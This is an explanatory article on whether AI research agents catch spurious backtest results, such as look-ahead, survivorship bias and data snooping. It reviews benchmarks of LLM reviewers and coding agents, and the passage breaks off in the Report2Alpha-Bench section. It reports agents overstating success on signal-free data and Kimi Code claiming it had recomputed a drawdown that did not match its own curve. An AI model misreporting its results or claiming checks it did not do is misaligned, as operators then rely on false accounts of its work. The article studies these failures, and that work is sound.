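# Can AI research agents catch spurious results in their own backtests and data analyses?

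## What a backtest is and how it can mislead an AI research agent

A backtest simulates how a trading rule would have performed on past data. For example, someone who thinks that the shares that rose most over the last year will keep rising turns that idea into a rule, applies it month by month to old prices, and adds up what it would have earned. *Backtesting & Simulation*, a reading in the 2026 curriculum of the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, divides the work into five steps: state the hypothesis, set the rules, form a portfolio according to them, rebalance it periodically, and compute performance and risk. In a CFA Institute survey of nearly 250 analysts, portfolio managers and wealth managers, half had run a backtest in the previous twelve months.

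Language models now run backtests too. A research agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes hypotheses, runs analyses with tools such as a Python interpreter, and decides what to try or report next. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes models that propose thousands of trading hypotheses a night. At that pace nobody reads every test, so much depends on whether the agent notices when a good result is false.

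Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, points out that the same inflation affects any agent, in trading or elsewhere, that searches a space of solutions and reports its own best result. This matters because agents do a growing share of AI research, including research on AI safety. Markets are convenient for studying the problem because they keep producing new data. *The Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing*, a textbook section that takes its title from a 2014 Deutsche Bank study, treats new data as the ultimate test of a strategy, which the researcher can run by waiting for new prices or by trading with pretend or real money. A strategy based on a false result tends to stop making money in such a test, but a false finding about how to train a safer model may not face a comparable test for a long time.

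### Two scores

Most backtests end with a Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return (the return minus what cash would have earned) divided by its standard deviation, or volatility. If a strategy beats cash by an average of 1% a month with a standard deviation of 4%, its monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.25. People usually state the ratio per year. Average return grows in proportion to time, but volatility grows only with the square root of time, so the annual figure is 0.25 × √12, or about 0.87. For comparison, the US stock market had a Sharpe ratio of 0.49 between 1976 and 2017.

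The ratio also determines how long it takes to tell skill from luck. Multiplying an annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years gives the t-statistic, which measures how far an average is from zero relative to its noise. Researchers conventionally look for a t-statistic of about 2. The strategy above needs a little over five years of data to reach that level, and a strategy with the stock market's Sharpe ratio needs almost seventeen.

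The information coefficient is the correlation between a signal's predictions and the returns that followed. Researchers use it to score a signal before they build a strategy on it. *X-Alpha* (2026), which describes a stock-research agent with a memory, computes the correlation between signal values and later returns across all stocks each day, then averages over days. For example, if a signal ranks five stocks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their returns then rank 2, 1, 4, 3, 5, the rank version of the coefficient for that day is 0.8.

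Averages over many days are far lower. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports coefficients of around 0.03 for typical single signals in cryptocurrency markets. If signals and returns both follow bell curves, 0.03 means an asset the signal places above average ends up above average about 51 times in 100. Because real effects are this small, a small mistake can produce a larger coefficient than a real discovery.

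### One pass of the loop

Guo and colleagues publish a record of one full iteration of AQuA, their system of trading-research agents. The goal, given in plain language, is to test whether a weak price rebound after a sudden fall in Bitcoin's open interest (the number of futures contracts outstanding) predicts a reversal. A managing agent turns the goal into a plan, and another agent searches five-minute market data for episodes that fit.

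From those episodes, the agent hypothesizes that a rebound is more likely to fail if aggressive buyers do not join it, because forced selling has ended but demand has not returned. The agent must also state which direction it predicts and what would refute the idea, such as evidence that recent price momentum already explains the effect. It then turns the hypothesis into a formula that a computer can run. Many agents write free-form code for this step, but AQuA's agents assemble the formula from a fixed list of operations.

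An evaluator then scores the signal by computing its information coefficients over several horizons and comparing it with simple baselines. The best signals in this family reached coefficients of 0.026 to 0.037. Next, a simulated portfolio trades the signal both in the predicted direction and in reverse, and the system keeps whichever result looks cleaner.

The system then stores in memory a "belief" that such rebounds are more likely to fail, along with an instruction to prioritize related mechanisms in later runs. The next run reads this memory before it proposes anything.

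This procedure is careful, and its demand for refutation conditions is stricter than much human practice, but errors can still get in. The formula might use a price slightly before it would have been available. The price history might omit assets that no longer trade. Keeping the better of two directions is itself a small search. The system cannot determine which of these things happened from the score it uses to admit a belief to memory.

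### Four errors

Look-ahead bias is the use of information that was not available at the simulated moment of decision. For example, a company whose financial year ends in December may publish its accounts in February, so a backtest that trades on those accounts in January uses them before they were public. Code can introduce the same error less visibly, for example by rescaling every data point with an average taken over the whole sample. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, considers gross look-ahead rare in mature research but subtler forms endemic. Language models can also introduce remembered look-ahead, which occurs when their training data includes the outcomes of the events they are tested on. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), an audit of 91 papers on trading with language models, found that almost none of the papers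 whose test period might overlap the model's training data controlled for this.

A backtest of today's S&P 500 members over the past twenty years contains only companies that did well enough to be in the index now. This is survivorship bias, the distortion that results when data leave out companies or funds that failed or were delisted. *The Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing* warns that most available databases have this bias, and that dropping stocks with missing values can mislead in a similar way. The remedy is point-in-time data, which show what was recorded on each past date, without later revisions or deletions. Nikolopoulos groups survivorship bias with leakage because the list of stocks already reveals which companies survived.

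A microstructure artifact is an apparent profit that comes from how prices are quoted and recorded, and that no trader could actually earn. At any moment a market has two prices, the ask, which buyers pay, and the slightly lower bid, which sellers receive. Recorded trade prices move between the two even when nothing about the asset has changed, so a rule that buys after every small drop appears to profit when the price moves back up. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026), a study of prediction markets, measured returns first at the midpoint between bid and ask, then with purchases at the ask and sales at the bid. Most of the apparent predictability disappeared once returns included the gap between the two prices. Half of the trading tests in the audit of 91 papers deduct no costs.

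Data snooping means trying many analyses on the same data and reporting the best as if it were the only one. If each of twenty worthless rules independently has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. *The Seven Sins of Quantitative Investing* retells the case of a strategy with an impressive backtest that bought stocks with an "S" as the third letter of their ticker symbol and bet against those with a "U". Such a backtest can mislead even if its code and data are perfect, because the fault lies in how many letters somebody tried. The audit of 91 papers calls a backtest "a claim about a search as much as about a market". Corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, which raises the threshold a strategy must beat as the number of trials grows, require knowing that number. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) complained in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial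 Charlatanism* that analysts and academics rarely report it, which leaves investors unable to judge how overfitted a proposal is.

### Why the loop selects for errors

Zhang describes autoresearch, an open project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent edits a training script, runs it for five minutes, keeps the change if the validation score improved, and repeats this all night. The loop works well in machine learning because a lower error on validation data usually means a better model. Zhang argues that the same loop in trading produces false discoveries, since a backtest that improves the score is by default overfitted, contaminated by look-ahead, missing trading costs, or profitable only because the market was rising.

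A backtest score is the sum of a real effect, luck and the effect of any errors, and the agent's search loop selects on the sum alone. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 signals. Twenty contain a real effect and have an information coefficient of 0.03, ten contain leaked future data and have one of 0.10, and the rest are near zero. Leaks make up 1% of the candidates but take all of the top ten places. Actual leaks can be far larger. A signal that Gencay deliberately built with future data had a Sharpe ratio of 35. Nikolopoulos describes a cascade in which leakage creates artificial predictability, selection favours it, and the researcher then attaches an economic explanation to the winning signal. On this view, a backtest always tests both the signal and the soundness of the work that produced it, and a high score cannot separate the two. Even a real signal tends to look better than it is once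 selected, because selection favours the samples in which luck helped.

In the thirteenth run of one of Zhang's campaigns, a language model proposed a rule for trading options on QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, only on Mondays and Tuesdays. The rule had a Sharpe ratio of 2.94 on the data used for discovery and 3.34 on a separate validation period, so any loop that accepted rules with a validation Sharpe ratio above 3 would have accepted it. On a final period that the search had not used, the ratio was 0.26. The rule still made a little money there, but 72 trades are too few to measure its performance precisely.

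An agent may run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results. Gencay concludes that this productivity amplifies the bias unless somebody counts the trials.

Memory carries the damage forward. Guo and colleagues write their loop as

$$R_{t+1} = U(R_t, H_t, C_t, E_t),$$

where $R_t$ is the stored research record before iteration $t$, $H_t$ the hypothesis, $C_t$ the formula or model built from it, and $E_t$ the evidence that came back. The system draws its next hypothesis in the light of $R_{t+1}$. If $E_t$ is false, it enters the record as a success and shapes every later proposal until something removes it. The agent then tries variants of the successful idea. Many of them will reuse the flawed ingredient, so they score well too, and their agreement looks like confirmation although all of it comes from one mistake. Guo and colleagues warn that recursive improvement can amplify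 an undetected error as readily as a genuine discovery. They offer this as a mechanism and have not measured its size, which would take, at the least, a comparison with the memory switched off.

### Preventing an error and catching one

A designer can make some errors impossible. If an agent can build signals only from backward-looking operations, and those operations work correctly, it cannot write a formula that uses tomorrow's price. Gencay calls look-ahead in such a system "inexpressible". Instructing the agent to avoid look-ahead is much less effective, because the agent can still access future data. Guo and colleagues make the same distinction when they call a language model's review of another model's code "advisory, not structural". However, prevention covers only the errors that the designer foresaw. An agent limited to backward-looking operations can still try a thousand formulas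 and report the luckiest, or use a price file that omits bankrupt companies.

Someone has to catch the remaining errors, and catching an error can involve three abilities: recognising a flaw when asked to look for one, finding a flaw unprompted in one's own work, and correcting or reporting it. Evidence that an agent has one of these abilities is not evidence that it has the others.

A model's ability to spot flaws when asked to look for them is the easiest to test. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in short synthetic backtests and asked models to audit them. When given a list of possible flaws, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged all 48 flawed pieces of code, but also 10 of the 48 sound ones. The test isolates a single reviewing skill, and the researchers state that a high score does not show that a model can validate a real strategy.

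An agent testing its own idea may have a promising score and no warning that anything is wrong. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four agents simulated monthly returns and let them build forecasting models and judge the results themselves. In 110 samples with no signal, the agents reported in 16% to 44% of cases that their forecasts would beat a simple historical average. A conventional statistical test gave a false positive in 8% of the same samples. Liu then added one sentence telling the three commercial agents to report success only if the result would pass a 5% significance test that accounted for every specification they had tried. Their false reports fell to between 0% and 3%.

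So the agents could apply a stricter standard but did not do so without the added sentence. However, some of the improvement came from reporting success less often even when the signal was real. In samples with a real but weak signal, the added sentence cut GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of reported success from 59% to 6%. A conventional test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have detected the signal in about 25% of these samples. Claude Opus 5.5's rate fell less, from 74% to 45%.

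An agent can diagnose a flaw correctly and still propose the wrong fix. In the test by Ulesov and colleagues, when the prompt warned that sound backtests were common, DeepSeek V4 Flash flagged every flawed piece of code, pointed to the right lines each time and raised no false alarms. But in six of the 48 cases it proposed a fix for a different kind of flaw, according to a strict keyword scorer that may have missed some unusual but valid fixes. Even if its code has no flaw left to fix, an agent that presents the hundredth rule it tried also needs to tell the reader that the other ninety-nine failed.

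## Can language models spot a planted flaw in a backtest?

Ulesov and colleagues tested whether language models can recognise a flaw when asked. They planted flaws in 48 short synthetic backtests, six for each of eight kinds of flaw. They paired each flawed backtest with a clean control, a sound version that has the same strategy, dates, code style and reporting and differs only in one detail of method. The items come in prose and code versions. Four language models produced 1,440 audits, and a fixed program scored the answers.

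The clean controls are important because the false-positive rate, the share of sound items wrongly flagged, can't be measured without them. A reviewer that objects to everything has perfect recall, because it flags every flawed item, but its false-positive rate is also 100%.

For example, a pair of programs might trade on the gap between the prices of two related shares. Both rescale the gap by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and both buy when the result falls below −2. The flawed program calculates the average and standard deviation over the whole price file, from 2015 to 2024, while the sound one uses only the 250 trading days before each decision. In Python, the flawed program uses `gap.mean()` where the sound one uses `gap.rolling(250).mean().shift(1)`, with the same change for the standard deviation. A reviewer who reads only the description of the strategy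 would see no difference.

### Three ways of asking

The researchers tested three prompts. The first did not list possible flaws. With that prompt, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the main model in the study, found the planted flaw in 35 of the 48 flawed code items, but it also flagged 45 of the 48 clean ones as flawed. The second prompt listed possible flaws, and the third added a warning that clean backtests were common. The model found all 48 flaws with each of these two prompts, with 10 false alarms under the second and none under the third.

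The third result is surprising because this sort of warning usually has a drawback. When Liu told agents to report success only if it would pass a stricter test, they also missed more of the real signals. DeepSeek V4 Flash stopped objecting to clean code without missing any more flaws. So it could tell flawed code from clean code all along, and most of its false alarms came from how the researchers had worded the question. Alternatively, the flaws may have been easy to spot once the model had the list. Because recall was at its ceiling, the test cannot show how much harder a flaw would have to be before the warning made the model more likely to miss it.

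The warning did not work for every model. The weakest of the four, a budget model, still flagged 38 of the 48 clean code items under the third prompt. Three of the four models had identical recall, but false-positive rates on the clean controls differed by 79 percentage points.

Counting every alarm on a clean control as a mistake may be unfair, because "clean" here means only free of the planted flaw. A short synthetic backtest omits many details that a careful reviewer might ask about, such as taxes or the source of the prices, and an open-ended question invites such complaints. Xue (2026) describes an answer key with this problem in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*. In the first version of that benchmark, some records broke two rules but the key listed only one, so auditors lost marks for reporting a real defect.

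Some of the 45 alarms under the first prompt may therefore be fair criticism of flaws that nobody planted. The 10 under the second prompt are harder to justify, since the list specified what the model should look for.

### The flaw that the main model missed

Without the list, recall depended heavily on the kind of flaw. DeepSeek V4 Flash found every case of look-ahead, survivorship bias and data snooping, but it missed full-sample preprocessing in five of six code items. It had 13 misses in total.

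Full-sample preprocessing means preparing earlier data with an average, a scale or a cut-off computed from all the data, including data from after the simulated moment of decision. The flawed program in the pair above does this. It is a form of look-ahead, but no line of the program trades on tomorrow's price, and the line that uses later data looks like routine data preparation.

Suppose a share trades at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 dollars in five successive years, and a rule holds it whenever the price is below its average. The average over all five years is 30, so a backtest using that average buys at 10, sells at 30 and triples its money. But an investor in the first year would have known only the price of 10, not the later prices that raise the average to 30. If the rule uses only the average to date, it never buys, because the price is never below that average.

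How much damage this does in practice depends on the data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared leaky and clean procedures on 2,047 tabular datasets, most without a meaningful time order. It scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Rescaling with statistics from the full dataset barely changed the AUC. The typical dataset had about 1,900 rows, and at that size the test rows have little effect on an average. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores inflated the AUC by 0.04 on average. If trading data behaved like these tables, a reviewer that caught data snooping but missed full-sample preprocessing would be missing the less harmful error.

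Smaller or less regular data can behave differently. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, gives an example with about 240 cases. The same classifier on the same ten splits reached 82.5% accuracy with scaling inside each training portion and 88.3% with scaling over all the data, a leak that lowered the error count by 14.

The effect can be even larger in finance. Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti (2026), in *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis*, examined the common practice in bond research of capping extreme monthly returns at thresholds computed from the whole sample. Suppose the lower threshold is −20% and a bond in the portfolio loses 60% in 2008. The backtest records a loss of 20%, although the investor would have lost 60%. If such losses fall more on the bonds the strategy owns than on those it bets against, the cap creates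 a false profit.

Dickerson and colleagues tested this on US corporate bonds from 2002 to 2024. A strategy that bought the bonds that had risen most over six months, and bet against those that had risen least, appeared to earn 0.30% a month with the cap but earned nothing without it. The twelve-month version lost 0.13% a month without the cap and appeared profitable with it. They also cite research on share options in which filters that used later data raised reported Sharpe ratios from 0.5 to above 5.

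These results are consistent with Roth's. A scaler changes the inputs to a model, and the change is tiny when there are enough independent rows, whereas a cap on returns changes the profits and losses that the backtest adds up. Prices also drift over time, as in the five-year example, so an average that includes later years can reveal the direction of the drift. Missing this flaw is therefore a serious weakness in a reviewer of backtests, even if it would be a minor one in a reviewer of medical tables.

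With the list, DeepSeek V4 Flash found all six cases, so it evidently had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it when asked the open question. Xue saw something similar with records of simulated trading decisions. When the prompt named the rule that a record might break, recall for that violation rose from 30% to 83% for deepseek-v4-pro and from 32% to 93% for glm-5. A general instruction to work step by step raised deepseek-v4-pro's recall only to 33% and glm-5's to 62%. Xue did not report false alarms for these prompts, so part of the gain may have come from the models flagging more records overall.

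A specific cue therefore seems to help more than a request for care. But somebody has to know about a flaw to put it on the list, and the benchmark planted only flaws that its designers had already classified, so its results with the list are closer to a best case than to a forecast for unfamiliar code. Guo and colleagues report that a reviewing agent in a real system approved a signal that divided the volume traded so far by the whole day's volume, a flaw similar to full-sample preprocessing.

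### What an alarm is worth

Half of the backtests in the benchmark are flawed, which is true of few real collections. Suppose instead that 20 of 100 backtests are flawed. At the rates DeepSeek V4 Flash showed on code, the prompt without a list would flag about 15 of the flawed backtests and 75 of the sound ones. One flag in six would be right, which is slightly worse than picking backtests at random. The prompt with the list would flag all 20 flawed backtests and about 17 sound ones, so a little over half of its flags would be right.

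Suppose a research agent discards every backtest the reviewer flags. Under the first prompt, it would discard 75 of its 80 sound backtests. If the reviewer also flagged none of the backtests whose flaws it missed, about five sound backtests and five flawed ones would remain, a higher proportion of flawed work than the agent started with.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. If $b$ is the share of backtests that are flawed, $r$ the reviewer's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the chance that a flagged backtest really is flawed is

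$$\frac{br}{br + (1-b)f}.$$

The third prompt's zero false alarms in 48 do not establish a rate of zero. Ulesov and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval that extends to 7.4%, which would mean about six false alarms among 80 sound backtests. The table uses that pessimistic figure.

| Prompt | 5% of backtests flawed | 20% flawed | 50% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 4% of alarms correct | 16% | 44% |
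| List of flaws | 20% | 55% | 83% |
| List and warning, assuming 7.4% false positives | 42% | 77% | 93% |

Which column of the table applies depends on when the review happens. An agent that sends every candidate to a reviewer may be near the left. An agent that sends only its winners is probably further to the right, because a search for high scores also selects for errors, as in the earlier example with 1,000 signals. Reviewing only the winners therefore makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but it also makes a missed flaw more damaging, because there is no other check before the decision to trade.

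The budget model shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. Given the list and the warning, it would raise about 63 false alarms among the 80 sound backtests. Even if it caught all 20 flawed ones, fewer than one in four of its alarms would be correct.

### Harder material and stronger models

These rates come from a small, tidy test with only six items per flaw. Detecting a flaw in one of six items is compatible with a true rate as high as 56%, and detecting it in all six with a rate as low as 61%. The gap between full-sample preprocessing and the best-recognised flaws is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. If the six items for a flaw resemble one another, the evidence is even weaker.

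The items are also short, and each flawed one contains a single planted flaw. Real research code often spans many files and can contain several flaws at once. Xue's main experiment gives some idea of how multiple flaws affect a reviewer. It used 100 records of agents' actions, 60 from simulated trading and 40 from a synthetic software-operations agent, and made three versions of each, with zero, one and two defects.

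In one trading case, the rules cap any single holding at 35% of the portfolio. The one-defect version shows an approved holding of 56%, with no record that anyone had reduced it to the limit. The two-defect version also changes the trading model's requested holding to 28%, so the approved holding differs from the request without explanation. According to the prompt, a record might contain zero, one or multiple defects.

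When the code had one flaw, deepseek-v4-pro reported it in 92 of 100 cases and glm-5 in 78. When a second flaw was added at the same step, deepseek-v4-pro reported the original one in 81 and glm-5 in 37. A high score on single flaws is therefore a rather poor guide to how well a model handles code with two, at least for glm-5.

The false alarms are more worrying. On the 100 records with no defect, deepseek-v4-pro reported a defect in 98 and glm-5 in 45. Their instructions included the rules and said there might be nothing to find, which is close to the prompt that cut DeepSeek V4 Flash's false alarms to zero. The gap may exist because "might contain zero" is a weaker hint than "clean ones are common", and because a long record of decisions offers more to object to than a short program. The perfect score on the rigged backtests seems specific to those backtests and that wording, and may not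 carry over to other tasks.

The four models in the rigged-backtest study were inexpensive, so the best models of 2026 may do better on the same items. But results from other fields give little reason to expect that using a stronger model is enough to solve the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to judge finished pieces of general software. Claude, GLM and Kimi models, including Claude Opus 5.5, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations, while GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The errors in the software arose naturally in agents' work, which probably makes them harder to see than a planted flaw, and the reviewers had no list of eight things to check.

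Prompts also affect strong models differently. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark on scientific papers, a structured prompt was tested on clean astrophysics papers. It cut the share of GPT-5.5's objections that were false from 8.7% to 3.4%, but raised Claude's from 1.0% to 5.2%. Prompting a model to be harsh can make its reviews worse. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests judgements of research ideas, an aggressive prompt led models to reject 64% of the sound ideas on average.

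Ulesov and colleagues also had no human baseline. Nobody knows how many of the 48 flaws a working analyst would find in the same snippets, or how many clean controls the analyst would flag, so 10 false alarms in 48 could be better or worse than ordinary practice. Human readers could also check the items themselves. *Tampered ML* (2026), which plants flaws in machine-learning experiments, showed people the original and altered designs side by side and asked which was sounder, then whether the planted flaw was fair and consequential.

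The models in the rigged-backtest study were also reviewing code someone else had supplied. Xue found no sign that deepseek-v4-pro or glm-5 went easier on records they had produced themselves, but the comparison could detect only a difference of about 17 percentage points or more. Xue also asked the models outright for defects, so the comparison did not test whether they would check their own work unprompted. In *FinCosmos*, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026) cite language models' tendency to flag clean backtests as rigged, and instead use programs to check the backtests that agents build.

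## Do agents notice errors in backtests they built themselves?

In an early version of AQuA, one agent wrote trading signals as free-form code, and a second agent checked each signal for look-ahead before the system trained a model on it. Guo and colleagues report that the first agent proposed a signal for how much of a day's trading had already happened. Its code divided the volume traded since the open by that day's total volume, which nobody knows until the market closes. But the signal's description mentioned only past trading, and the second agent approved the signal.

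Suppose 2 million shares have traded by 11:00. The ratio is 0.40 if the day ends at 5 million shares and 0.10 if it ends at 20 million, and the difference comes entirely from trading after 11:00. A low ratio at 11:00 therefore means heavy trading is on the way, and heavy trading tends to accompany large price moves. Dividing by the average daily volume of the previous 20 days would have avoided the problem. If that average is 10 million, the ratio is 0.20 in both cases.

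The error was discovered because the signal's information coefficient on held-out data was far higher than those of comparable signals. The coefficient collapsed after a clean re-split of the evaluation period, and a manual audit then found the full-day total in the code. Holding out data had not helped because the held-out days contained the same leak.

The collapse is a little puzzling, because moving the boundary between training and test dates does not change what the code divides by, so this leak should remain under any split by date. Guo and colleagues do not explain it. Perhaps the new split also kept the rest of each day out of the calculation, or perhaps a second fault produced some of the original score. Re-splitting is a good way to check whether a result depends on particular dates, but probably not a reliable way to find this sort of leak.

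A high score is not always a sign of error either. Guo and colleagues list eight simple price and volume signals for US shares, and none has a coefficient much above 0.03 in size. Their finished model for the same market reaches 0.084, so a rule that rejected everything above 0.05 would reject it. Conversely, if a small leak lifts a worthless signal to 0.03, the result looks like an ordinary discovery and nobody audits it.

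### Did the two agents share a blind spot?

Guo and colleagues argue that the reviewer failed because it had the same blind spot as the author. They say it reasoned about what the ratio was meant to measure and did not trace which minutes of data the code used. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin, consisting of a few incidents during development. They describe only two, this one and another in which a model received whole-day totals at midday. They do not report how many leaks the reviewer caught, so its miss rate is unknown.

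They also did not run the comparison that would test the explanation. If an agent shares blind spots with copies of itself, a reviewer built on a different model should catch more of the agent's leaks than a copy would, and the copy should catch a larger share of leaks in code written by other models. If the leaks are just hard to see, reviewers should miss them about equally often whichever agent wrote the code.

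The results in the previous section slightly favour the second possibility. In the test by Ulesov and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash usually missed a similar flaw in code it had not written unless it was given a list of flaws to look for, and Xue found no sign that models judged their own records more leniently. But different models are trained on much of the same text, so they could also share a weakness, in which case switching reviewers would achieve little.

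Agreement among reviewers doesn't show whether agents notice errors in their own backtests. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), which describes a system that improves its own tools as it searches for signals, reports that four language models reviewed 30 signals and returned 120 verdicts of "clean". The models may have agreed because there was nothing to find, since all 30 signals had already passed an automatic test for look-ahead, or because they all missed the same errors.

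The automatic test is more informative than the verdicts. It calculates a signal on artificial price data, changes every row after a chosen date, and calculates the signal again. If the signal uses only past data, its values up to that date cannot change. If the test were applied minute by minute to the volume ratio, raising the afternoon's volume from 3 million to 18 million shares would lower the 11:00 value from 0.40 to 0.10, which would show that the code uses afternoon data to calculate the morning value.

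A second version of the test removes the later rows. This helps catch a mistake that is easy to make in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. If a program at row 50 looks up the price 200 rows earlier, it requests row −150, and NumPy returns the row 150 places from the end of the file, which lies in the future. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* says code written by language models is particularly prone to such mistakes. An agent could run both tests on its own code without suspecting an error, so catching one need not depend on how well it reads the code.

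### The only winner among 138

Strict acceptance rules can miss the same kind of error. Zhang tested 138 hypotheses about hourly Bitcoin contracts on Kalshi, a US exchange whose contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The only hypothesis that passed used the trading volume in a window of time to predict what would happen in that same window.

Suppose the rule is that Bitcoin tends to end the hour higher when trading between two and three o'clock is unusually heavy. This may be true, but nobody can trade on it, because the volume isn't known until three o'clock, when the contract has already settled. The finding might be worth keeping as a description of the market, and Zhang now labels any result of this kind "descriptive-only" so that it cannot count as evidence for a trade.

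Zhang lists the case among the failures that the system's acceptance rules did not catch. Rules about profit after costs, sample size or stability from year to year do not check a hypothesis's inputs, so a leaked input can satisfy all of them. As in the earlier example with 1,000 signals, the search ranked the erroneous result first, and here no other result competed with it. The campaign used only 46 days of data, so even a real effect would have been hard to confirm. Zhang does not specify whether the hypothesis came from a language model or a fixed grid of combinations, so the case is better evidence about the checks than about any model's judgement.

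### Backtests built from nothing

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents make such errors, which individual cases cannot show, across 120 sessions in which agents had to build everything themselves. For each of ten tasks, a program drew a trading strategy from about 3.8 million combinations of six choices, such as how to select shares, how to weight them and how to limit losses. A language model then played an investor who wanted that strategy. The investor started with one vague idea and gave further details only when the agent asked about them.

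The agents had to find prices and company accounts themselves, on the web or through a financial data service, then write their own backtest and hand over the results. The investor told them not to use data from after a certain date, but never mentioned that anyone would check. Because nothing prompted the agents to look for an error, this is close to the situation that matters in practice.

Programs then inspected the files. They checked that no row of data was dated after the cutoff, that each simulated trade came on a later day than the signal behind it, and that any financial accounts used to decide on a purchase were already public. They also recalculated profits from the list of trades rather than using the reported figures. Programs and a language model together judged whether the strategy was the one the investor wanted.

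Cao and colleagues tested four coding agents: Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5), Codex (GPT-6.1 Sol), Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). Each agent attempted each task three times. No session passed every check.

| Check | Claude Code (of 30) | Codex (of 30) | Gemini CLI (of 30) | Kimi Code (of 30) | All (of 120) | Passed this and every earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
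| Delivered the requested strategy | 10 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 25 | 25 |
| Kept data within the cutoff | 11 | 24 | 11 | 9 | 55 | 15 |
| Avoided look-ahead in its trades | 21 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 63 | 14 |
| Delivered trades that reproduce the reported returns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### How much of the failure was look-ahead?

Look-ahead explains less of the zero than it might appear to. Most of the 120 sessions failed at the start because the agent had built the wrong strategy. Agents asked about only 54% to 64% of the details the investor didn't volunteer, and they mostly guessed the rest wrong. Only one of the 15 sessions with the right strategy and no late data failed the look-ahead check.

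The zero in the last row mostly reflects missing files. In 29 of the 35 sessions where the investor was satisfied, the agent had left out the list of trades or the prices, so nobody could recalculate the returns. A backtest without a list of trades may still be sound. Programs could rebuild some of the returns in five of the 35 sessions, all by Codex, but the results never matched the report.

The 57 sessions that failed the look-ahead check are an upper bound on the number with look-ahead in their trades, because a session also failed if the agent delivered nothing to inspect. For comparison, Cao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 without tools, and it failed both timing checks in all 30 sessions even though it could not run a backtest. Many of the agents' sessions also ended early. The investor left unsatisfied in 77 of the 120, and 70% of the agents' turns hit the five-minute limit.

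The 35 sessions that satisfied the investor give a better estimate, because in those the agent at least delivered something convincing. In 15 of them (43%), the agent used data from after the cutoff or placed trades before the signals that were supposed to trigger them.

Some of these violations may have been harmless. An agent told to stop at the end of 2024 might download prices up to the present, run the backtest correctly to 2024, and leave the later rows in the file. It would fail the cutoff check even though no trade used those rows. Claude Code avoided look-ahead in its trades in 21 sessions but kept its data within the cutoff in only 11, which would be consistent with this. Codex did well on both measures.

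### Checking a report against its own results

An agent needs no knowledge of finance to check its reported return and maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) against the curve of portfolio values that its own backtest produced. The reported figures matched the curve in 10 of the study's 35 accepted sessions and contradicted it in 11. In another 12, the agent reported figures but delivered no curve.

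In one session, the investor asked for a short-term reversal strategy, which buys shares that have recently fallen. Kimi Code delivered a strategy that ranked shares by 21-day momentum, which is nearly the opposite. It reported a maximum drawdown of 18.96% and wrote that it had recomputed its figures from the delivered curve, but the drawdown on that curve was 21.91%, which also exceeded the 20% at which the investor had wanted to stop. The investor was satisfied with the work. An agent's statement that it has checked its work is therefore weak evidence that the work is right.

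Reading such reports more carefully would not have been enough, because the errors were in the files and finding them required recalculation. A language model that judged the conversation and the report without the programs' recalculations would have accepted 17 of the 35 sessions, even though its grades agreed closely with those of two human experts.

These results come from ten tasks with a tight time limit. No human analysts attempted the same tasks, and an analyst with six turns of five minutes might also have skipped the checks. The two experts traced the cause of 60 failed sessions and blamed the agent for 53, the simulated investor for three and the grading for four, so flaws in the test explain few of the failures. But the study graded only what agents handed over, so its results don't show whether an agent overlooked a late row or saw it and ran out of time.

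### What changed when the agent received feedback

Cao and colleagues also gave Claude Code a memory that lasted across sessions, and let it practise each task until it passed. After every session it received its grades, usually with evidence such as the recalculated figures, and edited its memory before trying again. For checks that might reveal the hidden strategy, it saw only the score. It passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions per task and 506 in total.

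The agent could produce a backtest that passed every check, so the tasks were possible. In six of the ten tasks, the last problem the agent fixed was an ambiguous description of the strategy. The last problem was never a failed timing check, so timing errors were not the main obstacle. The agent also learned to include a list of trades with prices, which the agents without feedback had mostly left out.

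This evidence is about correcting errors that somebody else has found, which is easier than noticing them. One task took 132 sessions, and with that many attempts an agent may pass partly by luck or by learning the peculiarities of that task. On three of the tasks that took the fewest sessions, the agent failed at least as many checks shortly before passing as it had at the start. Cao and colleagues do not report how the practised agent performs on strategies it has not seen, so it is unclear whether it learned a habit of checking or just the solutions to ten separate tasks.

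### An error noticed seven rounds late

An agent can find an error in its own work and still have that work ruined by it. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) tested four models on turning seven Chinese brokerage reports into signals for ranking shares. In each of a run's seven rounds, the agent proposed ideas, wrote code and read the results on data from 2022 and 2023. The benchmark then scored the signals on data from 2024 and 2025. The agents had to compute each signal at the market's open, so they could not use that day's closing price.

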